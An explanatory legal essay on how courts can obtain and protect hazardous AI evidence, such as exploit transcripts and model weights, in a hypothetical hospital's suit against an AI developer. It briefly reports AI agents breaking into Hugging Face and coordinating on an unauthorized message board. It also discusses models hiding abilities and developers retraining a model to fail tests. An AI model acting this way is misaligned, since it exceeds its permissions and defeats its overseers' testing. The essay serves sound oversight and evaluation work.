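Rule 37 lets federal judges penalize parties that obstruct discovery in civil cases. If the developer disobeys an order to produce the transcript, the judge can treat a disputed fact as established, bar the developer from offering evidence on it, strike a defense, or enter judgment for the hospital without a trial. The judge can also hold the developer in contempt, and will usually make it pay the legal costs that its disobedience caused.

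The rule is more lenient about lost electronic records. If the developer failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and cannot replace them, the judge may do only what is needed to cure the harm to the hospital. The judge may not tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable unless the developer meant to deprive the hospital of them.

In the ChatGPT case, the outlets asked the court, as a sanction, to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and repetition of their work. They also asked it to bar OpenAI from disputing that finding or relying on the 20 million conversations. A similar order in the hospital's case would require the jury to accept that the developer knew what its model could do. When deciding on sanctions, federal courts in New York consider whether the party disobeyed willfully, whether a lighter penalty would work, how long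 the disobedience lasted and whether the party had a warning.

A party that cannot comply with a disclosure order has some protection. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), Swiss law prevented a company from handing over bank records in a lawsuit it had brought. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have dismissed the suit, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. But the Court said a judge might still draw unfavorable conclusions from the missing records. An AI developer whose government forbade it to disclose a transcript could make a similar argument.

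### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, in California in October 2019. They alleged that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus on more than 1,400 people's phones. NSO argued that foreign law limited what it could disclose. Judge Phyllis Hamilton applied a test from *Richmark*, an earlier appeals-court case, which weighs the other country's interests against factors such as the importance of the evidence and the precision of the request. According to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, an account by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk, she ruled that the Israeli restrictions did not excuse NSO from producing material that was important and specific enough.

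On February 23, 2024, Hamilton ordered NSO to disclose information about the spyware, and she later clarified that this included Pegasus's source code. WhatsApp said that NSO gave it only the code for an Amazon server, as Security Affairs' *U.S. court rules against NSO Group WhatsApp lawsuit* reports. NSO also made code available, but only to Israeli citizens who were in Israel, according to The Record's *Judge rules NSO Group liable for hack of 1400 WhatsApp users*. News Sniffer's *US judge finds Pegasus spyware maker liable over WhatsApp hack* quotes Hamilton calling this "simply impracticable". A developer would risk the same response if it let the hospital's expert read a transcript only under conditions the expert could not meet.

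Hamilton found NSO liable on December 20, 2024, and granted WhatsApp's request for sanctions, but declined to impose harsher ones. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and more than $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed. NSO lost partly because it withheld its code and partly because it had acknowledged a good deal about how its installation server worked. Withholding the code also meant that NSO couldn't use it to contradict WhatsApp's account.

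### United States v. Michaud

In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website where people shared child sexual abuse material, and used a hacking tool to identify visitors. Prosecutors charged one of them, Jay Michaud, whose lawyers asked for the tool's full code to find out what it had done to his computer. The government refused, even when the lawyers offered to accept any security measure required, including having an expert with a security clearance read the code at a secure government site.

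Judge Robert Bryan ordered disclosure on February 17, 2016. He did not think Michaud had to accept the government's assurances that the code would not help the defense. On May 12, after hearing the government's reasons in private, Bryan decided that it did not have to disclose the full code, even under a protective order, although he still thought the defense needed it. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (2016) described the resulting puzzle, in which Michaud had a right to review code that the government had a right not to produce.

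A week later Bryan excluded the evidence the FBI had gathered with the tool. RAND's *The Future of Cyber Investigations at the FBI Is Unclear* (2016) attributes the ruling to the FBI's refusal to reveal its exploit. The government appealed, but in March 2017 it moved to drop the case to keep the code secret. It asked for a dismissal that would let it charge Michaud again if it could disclose the code before the time limit for prosecution ran out.

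Michaud's case was unusual because most prosecutions from the Playpen operation ended in convictions. The *Order on Government's Motion Seeking Clarification* concerns another defendant who asked for the full code. In November 2016 the court refused to exclude related evidence after considering the request under CIPA, which lets judges approve substitutes for classified evidence in criminal cases. The court later dismissed two of the charges.

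### Who can walk away

The government kept its code secret by giving up its case against Michaud. NSO could not do the same because it was the defendant. A private plaintiff, like a prosecutor, can drop a case to avoid disclosure. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024, reasoning that disclosure could reveal its security measures, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. The hospital could likewise withdraw if the developer demanded a detailed map of the hospital's network.

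This imbalance gives a plaintiff a reason to demand the one record the developer cannot safely hand over. If the developer refuses, a sanction might win the hospital a point it could not have proved. A judge can discourage this tactic by asking how the hospital responded to the developer's offers. If the hospital turned down a clear admission, a detailed summary and an expert's answer without explaining what was missing, the judge should not impose a severe sanction on the developer.

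The developer can settle, produce the transcript, risk a sanction, or concede what the transcript would prove. Short of a settlement, a concession is often the safest result for patients at other hospitals, because the commands stay secret while the jury still learns what the developer knew. The judge could therefore ask the developer either to admit that it knew its model could carry out this kind of attack or to let an expert read the transcript under guard. If the developer believes the transcript shows a failed attack, it has good reason to let the expert read it. If it refuses both, the judge should doubt that the danger of a leak is its main concern.

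## Drafting a protective order for hazardous material

If the developer agrees to let the hospital's expert read the exploit transcript, including the commands, it will first want a protective order that sets out who else may read the transcript, how they must store it and what they must do if it leaks. Under Rule 26(c), a federal judge who finds good cause can issue such an order to shield someone from harms that include embarrassment, oppression and undue expense. Courts apply this test flexibly, and the two sides often agree on a draft for the judge to sign. If neither side mentions the danger to outsiders, the judge may have no reason to consider it.

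These orders restrict speech, but the Supreme Court allowed them in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984) if there is good cause, the order is limited to pretrial discovery, and people stay free to publish the same information if they get it elsewhere. Under the last condition, if the hospital's own investigators recovered the attackers' exploit from its servers, the order would not cover their copy.

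### The order in the authors' cases against OpenAI

The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) is a useful model because it is recent and fairly strict. It governs discovery in the copyright infringement cases that John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and other authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Lawyers for both sides agreed on the terms, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed the order on March 19, 2025.

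The order has three main tiers. A party may mark material "Confidential" if the material qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c). The opposing side's employees can read it if they need it for the case, though most must sign a nondisclosure agreement first. The "attorneys' eyes only" tier is for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm. Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers, experts, vendors and some witnesses can read it, but the opposing side's ordinary staff cannot. The source-code tier covers computer code and detailed technical designs that meet the same test of harm. Only the opposing side's outside lawyers and three outside experts have access, and they must read the code on a computer with no network connection. Many orders are looser. The order in *Horn v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District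 of Washington, has only two tiers, and in-house lawyers who need the material can read both.

The developer could probably put the transcript's commands in the source-code tier, because an exploit is computer code. But the order counts an expert and the expert's support staff as one person, so three experts and their staff could easily add up to a dozen readers.

The order's definition of harm is a bigger problem. A party may label material only if the law restricts it, or if disclosure would harm the party's own interests or those of a third party to whom it owes a duty of confidentiality. The developer owes no such duty to patients at other hospitals, so the danger to them would not justify a label. The developer would have to argue that a leak would damage its business, which is probably true but is not the main reason to keep an exploit secret. A *Stipulated Protective Order* (2023)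 from an antitrust suit against Amazon is narrower still. Its top tier covers only material whose disclosure is likely to cause the producing party economic harm or a significant competitive disadvantage.

Several clauses in the OpenAI order stop people from getting around the tiers and would also work for an exploit. Copies, summaries and testimony receive the same protection as the original, so a lawyer cannot reveal a document by paraphrasing it. Recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit. A party may label only the parts of a document that qualify, and its opponent can challenge a label at any time, which discourages a developer from marking everything.

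The clause on vetting experts is poorly suited to hazardous material because it covers only ties to competitors. Before showing an expert anything in the top two tiers, lawyers must check whether the expert has ever worked or consulted for a direct competitor, which the order defines as any company that develops AI products for the public. If the expert has, the lawyers must give the expert's name to the other side, which has 10 days to ask the judge to block the disclosure. A consultant who once sold stolen data could pass this check, but an engineer who used to test models for an AI company would fail it, even though few people would be better at reading the transcript.

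If a party receives a subpoena for the documents in another lawsuit, it must tell the company that produced them and withhold them while that company seeks protection from the other court. This prevents the documents from reaching another case without the company's knowledge. But the clause covers only demands "issued in other litigation". Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI came before any lawsuit, so a demand like it might fall outside the clause, as would one from a congressional committee.

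Anyone who learns that they have disclosed material to the wrong person must notify the producing party immediately and try to retrieve every copy. This duty may not apply when hackers steal a file, because the recipient has not clearly "disclosed" it. The order's separate clause on data breaches covers only personal details such as Social Security numbers.

Within 60 days after the case and all appeals end, recipients must return or destroy the material and certify that they have done so. They may keep archival copies of court filings, expert reports and lawyers' notes, so an exploit quoted in an expert's report could remain on a law firm's server for decades.

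### Terms to add for hazardous material

The developer and the hospital could keep most of this order and add a tier for hazardous material. The table gives wording they might start from, with suggested numbers that a judge should adjust to the case.

| Added term | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| Hazardous tier | Material is hazardous if it would substantially help a reader cause serious harm to anyone, including people outside this case. The holder must mark only the hazardous passages and give a reason for each. |
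| Cap on readers | Four named people on the requesting side may read hazardous material. Assistants count toward the four. The judge may add or replace readers. |
| Vetting of experts | Each expert must disclose past employers, clients and any breach of a confidentiality order. The holder has five business days to object, and the judge decides. |
| Foreign access | Nobody may send hazardous material abroad or open it there. If export law requires a license before a person may see an item, that person must wait for the license. |
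| Secure storage | Readers must keep hazardous material encrypted, on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. |
| Logs | A neutral custodian records who opened each file, when, and what they printed. The holder may see the log only if the judge finds reason to suspect a leak. |
| Breach notice | Anyone who suspects a leak or theft must tell the holder and the court within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. |
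| Demands from other authorities | Anyone who receives a demand from a court, agency, legislature or member of the public must send the holder a copy within two business days. As far as the law allows, they must then wait 14 days before complying. |
| Return or destruction | Readers must return or destroy each item within 14 days after they stop needing it. This includes passages in notes, reports, backups and archives. |

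Each of these terms creates difficulties, mostly for the hospital. A cap of four readers keeps the chance of a leak to about 2%, at the earlier illustrative rate of 0.5% per reader. But the hospital may need one expert on software flaws, another on AI testing and at least two lawyers, which leaves no room for a paralegal. If one of them falls ill before a deadline, the case could stall, so the judge should be able to approve a replacement within a day or two.

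Vetting could let the developer influence who testifies against it. Lawyers can normally keep a consultant's name secret if they do not plan to call that person as a witness, and the OpenAI order lets them vet an expert without naming that expert. The draft clause would always reveal the name. A developer could also delay the case by weeks by objecting to each candidate. To prevent this, a neutral third party could run the check and tell the developer only whether the expert passed. The judge could also make a party that objects without good reason pay for the delay.

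The limit on foreign access has a legal basis, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The order in the Amazon case bars the release of protected material to "any foreign national (even if within the United States)", but it also allows view-only access from abroad if the files stay on an American server. These two rules are hard to reconcile for a foreign expert. View-only access also gives little protection to a short exploit, because someone could copy it from the screen by hand.

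The draft wording restricts where anyone may open the material and leaves nationality to the export rules, which cover only some technology. A ban based on nationality alone would exclude many good researchers, including permanent residents, whom the export rules generally treat like citizens, and it would not stop an American from leaking the material.

Secure storage costs money, and an expert who works alone may have no locked room. The Amazon order requires recipients to run a security program that meets a recognized standard. The plaintiff objected that the standards were complex and burdensome for individual experts, but the judge adopted the defendants' terms. When the material is hazardous, it would be fair to ask the developer to pay for the computer and the room, since the developer wants the restriction. The developer could also host the reading itself, although that creates other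 problems.

Access logs help investigators trace a leak, but they also reveal what the hospital's lawyers plan to argue by showing which pages they studied. The OpenAI order requires lawyers to keep a log of the experts who received protected material, and the producing party can get it only at the end of the case and with a good reason. This delay protects the lawyers' strategy, but the log arrives too late to help contain a leak. A neutral custodian could check the log as soon as anyone reported a suspected leak.

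A 24-hour deadline will produce false alarms, and lawyers may hesitate to report a suspicion that could be used against them. The order could provide that a report is not an admission of fault. If the material reveals a software flaw, the holder should also have to warn the software's maker so it can start on an emergency fix. The OpenAI order requires notice only to the producing party.

The waiting period for other authorities could delay an investigation that protects the public. A reader might find that the developer was hiding an urgent danger and be unable to tell a regulator. The order should let that reader ask the judge, privately and at short notice, for permission to send the evidence to an agency that can store it safely. The order cannot override a valid demand from Congress, so the draft applies only "as far as the law allows".

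Destroying every copy of the transcript could hurt the next victim. If a second hospital sued a year later, its lawyers would need the same transcript and would have to fight for access to it again. The developer should therefore have to keep the original for as long as other victims could sue. The first hospital's lawyers will also want some record of their work in case the hospital later accuses them of negligence, but notes that leave out the commands should be enough.

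### Orders that restrict AI tools

The OpenAI order has no clause on whether lawyers may put protected documents into an AI tool, even though it governs a case about AI. Judges have begun adding such clauses since mid-2025. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) compares several of them, and the electronic-discovery organization EDRM (2026) reproduces a later one from *United States v. Hoskins*.

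| Order | Material covered | When someone may use an AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *United States v. Jackson*, June 2025 | Protected material | If everyone who keeps rights to the data has explicitly agreed to be covered by the order |
| *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, July 2025 | Confidential data | Never, if the tool is generative |
| *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, March 2026 | Everything produced in discovery | If the tool is secure and the other side has had notice and a chance to object |
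| *Morgan v. V2X*, March 2026 | Confidential information | If the provider's contract bars training on the data, limits sharing and allows deletion |
| *United States v. Hoskins*, May 2026 | Material the government hands over under the order | If the government acknowledges written notice and the defense lawyer certifies that the tool is secure |

The wording in *Jackson* applies to any AI tool, "generative or not", and depends on who has rights to the data. Bush points out that few commercial providers will agree to be covered by an order in someone else's case, so in practice this wording may rule out most of them. *Morgan* requires only a suitable contract between the provider and its customer, which many business accounts already have. *Hoskins* defines an AI tool most broadly, as any automated system that uses "statistical modeling, machine learning, or similar techniques" to produce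 outputs. Read literally, that could include the ordinary software lawyers use to rank search results.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the plaintiff had no lawyer and was using AI to prepare. He proposed allowing any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" if its terms of service ruled out human review and training on the data. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell thought this too weak, and found the employer's draft too closely fitted to the employer's own contracts with AI providers. She wrote her own clause and ordered the plaintiff to name any tool he had already used on confidential documents. She acknowledged that her clause would bar most free and cheap tools, putting people without lawyers at a disadvantage, and warned both sides not to label too much as confidential.

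In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, people who live near a chemical plant blame its emissions for their injuries. The protective order already restricted the use of AI tools with confidential documents, and the defendants asked Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell to extend the restriction to everything they produced. She agreed, partly because data can't practically be retrieved from a public tool that has trained on it and because the plant belongs to a critical industry. The plaintiffs argued that they could still post the same nonconfidential documents on a website. Mitchell thought public AI tools posed a risk on a different scale, but the plaintiffs had a point, because AI companies can collect training data from websites too.

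Lawyers disagree about how widely this decision applies. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, think its main message applies to every case, while Bush warns that asking for the same restriction in a routine contract dispute could look obstructive. A magistrate judge in California refused to add an AI clause in *Litton v. Roblox* in May 2026 because her standing order already dealt with AI. Michael Berman, commenting for EDRM, objected that the standing order seemed to concern court filings, not what lawyers do with the other side's documents.

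These clauses are mainly meant to keep data from spreading. With an exploit, a capable model might also work out the commands that the developer had blacked out. A business account that satisfies *Morgan* would not prevent this. Banning AI tools completely would also cause trouble, because four people could not read the longest test runs unaided. For the hazardous tier, the order could allow only a tool that runs on the secure computer without a network connection, and let only a neutral expert use it to restore missing passages. An open-weight model would work, though it may be less capable than the best commercial models.

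### The license terms that spread inside Samsung

Apple's patent suit against Samsung shows how a small mistake can defeat an attorneys'-eyes-only tier. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the events in *Apple, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2014). In March 2012, a junior lawyer working late at Quinn Emanuel, Samsung's law firm, failed to black out the part of an expert's report that gave the terms of Apple's patent licenses with Nokia, Ericsson and others. The firm put the report on a file-transfer site and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for opening it. Over 200 people who weren't allowed to see the terms eventually received them.

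The junior lawyer noticed the mistake that December and told two senior colleagues. The firm asked a Samsung lawyer to delete one copy but did not tell Apple, although the order required it to do so immediately. In January the firm sent him a new version and an email chain showing where the secret terms appeared in the old one. According to a Nokia executive, a Samsung executive recited the terms of Nokia's license at a negotiation in June 2013 and explained that "all information leaks". Quinn Emanuel notified Apple on August 1, more than 16 months after posting the report.

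Grewal ruled that someone can violate a protective order without meaning to. He imposed sanctions for the lack of safeguards that let the report spread and for the failure to notify Apple, but not for the original slip, which he thought bound to happen sometimes in a case that size. After hearing Samsung's explanations, he was not persuaded that it had used the terms in its negotiations, so he limited the penalty to legal costs. A later order from the same court, *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd* (2014), set these at $1,145,027.95 for Nokia and $893,825.77 for Apple. By then it had emerged that Apple had also mistakenly published the Nokia terms in a court filing.

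If the report had contained a working exploit, 16 months would have been long enough for someone to use it. Limiting access to four readers would have made the email to 90 employees a violation, and keeping the report on a computer with no network connection would have made that email much harder to send. The 24-hour deadline would have helped less, because the firm had already ignored a duty to report immediately.

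### The deliberate leak of the Zyprexa documents

An expert witness deliberately leaked documents from lawsuits over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. The patients who sued its maker, Eli Lilly, said the drug had caused weight gain and diabetes. In November 2006 their lawyers gave the expert, David Egilman, half a million confidential documents, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Second Circuit Upholds Judge Weinstein's Injunction Blocking End Run Around Protective Order* (2010). Lilly's *Proposed Findings of Fact* adds that he later received remote access to the plaintiffs' shared database.

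Egilman had agreed in writing to obey the protective order. FindLaw's *An Expert's Escapade, a Cautionary Tale* describes how he almost immediately began discussing the documents with Alex Berenson, a reporter at The New York Times. Berenson suggested that he contact James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, who then subpoenaed the files. Egilman told Lilly about the subpoena but did not tell the lawyers who had hired him. He began sending the files on December 13, before Lilly had responded. When Lilly found out two days later, Gottstein had already started forwarding them to Berenson and others.

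In front-page articles, Berenson reported that the company's executives had hidden from doctors what they knew about the drug's connection with obesity and raised blood sugar. Lilly denied this. PharmaTimes' *Lilly wins court case to get leaked Zyprexa documents back* reports that Judge Jack Weinstein ordered ten people to return the documents and any copies. Within two months, the dispute had spread to advocacy groups and an anonymous "John Doe", who were among those opposing Lilly in *In re Zyprexa Injunction* (2007) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. An appeals court upheld the injunction in 2010.

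The leak arguably served the public, and Weinstein himself later decided to unseal documents about the drug, according to *Judge to Unseal Documents on the Eli Lilly Drug Zyprexa*, a news report reposted by CorpWatch. Some experts might not leak if they had a quick way to ask the judge for permission to alert a regulator, but this probably would not satisfy an expert who wants the story in a newspaper. Making that expert view the material on a computer that cannot copy files is a better safeguard than relying on a signed promise of confidentiality.

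### What penalties can and cannot do

A judge can punish a breach as contempt of court, with fines or even jail. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Rule 37's penalties also apply to protective orders. Grewal could use them because the appeals court above his allows it, but he noted that another does not. The threat of punishment works best on people with something to lose, such as a law firm that would have to pay $2 million and have its failures described in a published order. It is less likely to deter a ransomware group that finds the file online, because the group never signed anything and the judge may never learn its members' names.

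Money from sanctions also goes to the wrong people. Apple and Nokia recovered legal costs because they were in court to ask for them. Patients at other hospitals would normally get nothing from a sanction in the first hospital's lawsuit, even if the leaked exploit shut down their emergency rooms.

An order to return documents can recover some copies, but people who have read them will still know what they contain. If a leak would cause damage that could not be limited afterward, as with a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, the judge should keep the material out of the exchange and rely on a safer substitute, because even a well-drafted order depends on every reader obeying it.

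## Arranging secure inspection of documents, models and weights

In a secure inspection, the hospital's expert goes to where the transcript or model is kept, examines it under supervision, and takes away only notes. The expert then has no copy to forward, and a thief would find much less on the expert's laptop. The protective order still governs the notes. However, the expert has to rely on equipment and staff that the developer may control.

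### The inspection room in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that it had trained its models on their books without permission. Their lawyers needed to search the training data, which OpenAI treats as a valuable secret. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on a protocol for the search.

OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer at its San Francisco office, with no connection to the internet or any other network. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before visiting, then show identification and sign a visitor log. They could not bring computers, phones or cameras into the room. OpenAI could supply a separate computer for notes, and at the end of each day the visitors could copy their notes to another device while OpenAI's representatives watched. The notes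 could describe the training data but not reproduce any of it.

A lawyer who wants to show a judge a particular page will need a printout. The same court's model order for patent cases, which deals with source code, sensibly lets the visiting side ask for paper copies of limited portions that it reasonably needs for a filing, an expert report, a deposition or trial, but not just to read the code somewhere more convenient. The visiting side must lock up the copies and record who has inspected them. The model order also lets the host watch the visitors, but only to make sure they don't copy anything.

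These rules protect training data well, because nobody can memorize millions of books. They protect an exploit less well, because it may be short enough for an expert to remember or rewrite in their own words. In the hospital's case, a neutral expert rather than the developer should therefore check the notes for commands before anyone takes them out of the room, which might take a few minutes a day.

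The inspectors' work also needs a backup. In their copyright case, The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that the company had set up. On November 14, 2024, after the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the search results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure, and the newspapers said they could no longer use the data to show where OpenAI had used their articles. Their lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were actually lost. A nightly copy held by a neutral custodian would have avoided this dispute.

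### The price of questioning a model

Every answer from a model uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, whereas reading a transcript costs little once the inspection room is set up. The Times and OpenAI fought over this cost too. OpenAI proposed giving the plaintiffs' expert $15,000 worth of free queries, measured at its retail prices, and charging the plaintiffs half the retail price after that. In September 2024 the Times told the court that talks had reached an impasse, and estimated that the plaintiffs needed $800,000 worth of queries. Under OpenAI's proposal, they would have paid about $392,500 of that.

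The Times complained that OpenAI would not say what it cost to run the queries. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs wanted to run an arbitrary and probably unnecessary number of searches at OpenAI's expense. Both had a point, because retail prices include profit and are a poor measure of the burden on the company, but a party that pays nothing for queries has little reason to plan them carefully.

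A judge can test such estimates by asking what the examiner hopes to find and how rare it is. If a model succeeds in a fraction q of attempts, the number of attempts n needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

Suppose each attempt costs $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British government's Zero Energy test did. If the model succeeds 4% of the time, the examiner needs 74 attempts, costing about $12,400. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the examiner needs 299 attempts, costing about $50,200. A $15,000 allowance would cover only the first case. The judge could start with a modest allowance and increase it if the early results justify it.

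### What each level of access can prove

How deeply the examiner needs to look inside the model also depends on their questions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside safety testers, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to test it. The table applies these levels to the hospital's case.

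| Level | What the examiner gets | What it could prove for the hospital | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Black box | Prompts and replies, including the model's written reasoning, with filters off and a version that does not refuse; basic facts about safeguards and internal tests | The model can carry out this kind of attack | If the model fails, whether it lacks the ability or the examiner tested it badly |
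| 2. Grey box | Also the probability of each word fragment, and the ability to train the model further; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | How likely a particular reply is, and whether refusals hide an ability | Whether the attackers, who may have been unable to retrain the model, could have used that ability |
| 3. White box | Also the model's internal calculations; full internal test reports and transcripts | Whether the model was hiding an ability, and what the developer's tests had found | Whether a reasonable company would have acted differently |

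The probabilities at the second level can save a great deal of sampling. A language model writes one token at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of an exact reply is the product of these, so an examiner can add their logarithms:

log P(reply) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

If the model would write a certain command once in 10,000 tries, the examiner would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. An examiner who has access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of that command in one pass. This covers only one exact wording, though, and the model might have many other ways to write a command that does the same thing.

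White-box access is harder to justify. Researchers have used it on openly downloadable models to find harmful behavior that they had missed with prompts alone. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator appeared to have tried it on a closed model, so a judge might be ordering something untried. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, because an examiner who can see enough of a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct some of its weights.

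The hospital can ask for different levels of access to different things, and the most useful combination would probably be black-box access to the model and level-three access to the records. An examiner can prove what the model can do by making it attack a copy of the hospital's network, but the hospital needs the old test reports to prove what the developer knew before the real attack. Charnock and colleagues agree that companies can mix levels, but warn that one kind of access does not fully replace another.

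Inspectors also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Two outside groups that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week. If the hospital's expert gets three days in the room and finds nothing, the developer should not be allowed to present that as proof that the model was safe.

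### When the weights matter, and how to identify them

Almost no lawsuit requires the developer to hand over the weights. Even white-box testing can run through an interface on the developer's own servers, so the examiner never receives the weights. The main exceptions are cases about the weights themselves, such as a claim that one company copied another's model, and cases in which the developer has gone out of business or nobody trusts it to run the test. In these cases, a neutral expert could load the weights at a guarded site.

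The hospital needs the developer to keep the weights, because companies retire old models and the version the attackers used may no longer be running anywhere by the time of trial. The hospital should ask the court early for an order preserving that version, along with its filters, its tools and the standing instructions the developer gave it. The developer can comply without moving the files off its premises or giving anyone new access to them.

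The examiner also has to know that the model being inspected is the right one. A cryptographic hash, the kind of digital fingerprint Anthropic used for its withheld reports on software flaws, can help. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one weight would change the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

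Suppose the developer recorded the hash of its weights on the day it released the model, and its server logs show the hash of the model that handled requests from the attackers' account. In the inspection room, a neutral expert computes the hash of the model on the test machine. If all three hashes match, the examiner is testing the same weights that the attackers used, provided the developer's records are accurate.

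A hash made after the lawsuit began is much weaker evidence than one made before. It shows that nobody has changed the file since it was hashed, but the developer could have hashed the wrong file. A mismatch can also mislead, because companies sometimes run a compressed copy of a model that behaves almost identically but has a different hash. The filters and instructions need their own hashes, because the hash of the weights does not cover them.

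### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Sometimes the developer won't give the hospital's expert access to the weights, and the expert won't let the developer see the questions. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, can satisfy both. It keeps its data encrypted so that neither the rest of the machine nor the machine's owner can read it. The developer loads the weights, the expert loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Through a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the software inside, so both sides can check that it is the program they approved.

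Protected mode can slow computation only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Setting up the system takes more effort. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require every party to be online at the same time. They add that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

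An enclave's guarantee also depends on who has physical access to the hardware. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from its enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment. If the developer keeps the server in its own building, the hospital's expert has reason to worry about such an attack, so a neutral custodian should hold the server instead.

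A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. It relies on mathematics rather than on a trusted chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them, and then supplies a proof with each reply that the committed model produced that reply. The hospital's expert could check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer secretly substituted a weaker model, it could not practically fake the proof.

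Such proofs are expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. If the price of a $168 test rose in proportion, one run would cost roughly $11,800 to $16,000. An expert might reasonably ask for proofs of only a few decisive replies.

Proofs of this kind show that a reply came from the committed model but, like hashes, can't show that the developer committed to the model the attackers used. They also don't hide the questions from the developer, which has to run the model to produce the proof. Neither an enclave nor a proof can show that the examiner asked good questions. In an ordinary lawsuit, a neutral expert who stands beside the machine and checks a hash will usually be cheaper and easier to explain to a jury.

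### Keeping the questions from the developer

If the developer saw the hospital's questions before the test, it could train the model to refuse them or answer badly. Seeing them afterward would still reveal how the hospital planned to argue its case. The questions may also be hazardous, because a good test of whether the model can repeat the attack has to describe part of the attack.

The developer preserves the model and gives the court its hash before the examiner reveals any questions. The examiner then tests the model on an isolated computer, and the logs go to a neutral custodian, not to the developer. This order prevents the developer from seeing the questions and then retraining the model to fail.

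The developer also needs protection from the examiner, who could ask 500 questions and report only the 20 that made the model look dangerous. To rule this out, the examiner can write the list of questions in advance and give the court a hash of it. When the report comes out, the developer receives the full list and checks it against the hash. The examiner should add a long random string to the list before hashing it. Otherwise, the developer might guess a short question and confirm the guess by hashing it.

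A list of questions fixed in advance doesn't suit every test, because many of the best questions will occur to examiners only after they see the model partly succeed. The judge can allow these follow-up questions as long as the custodian's log includes all of them and the report identifies which questions were on the original list.

Secrecy prevents the developer from monitoring for misuse, which is a drawback when the filters are off. The custodian has to monitor instead, and the machine must have no route to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute learned the importance of this isolation when data left one of its test systems.

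Hiding the questions permanently would be harder to justify, because the developer has to be able to challenge the test at trial. A court expert can usually reveal them without harm once the test is over. An organization that uses the same questions on every company's models would lose a good test by revealing them, so it might reasonably ask to show them only to the developer's outside expert.

### How outside reviewers fared in 2026

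Several times in 2026, AI developers invited outsiders to examine their internal records, without a court order requiring it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three people worked at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could see.

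OpenAI planned a two-day visit and gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had posted to an unauthorized message board. METR significantly revised and expanded its report after each return visit. The hospital should ask for the right to come back, because its expert may not know what is missing until they have studied the first batch.

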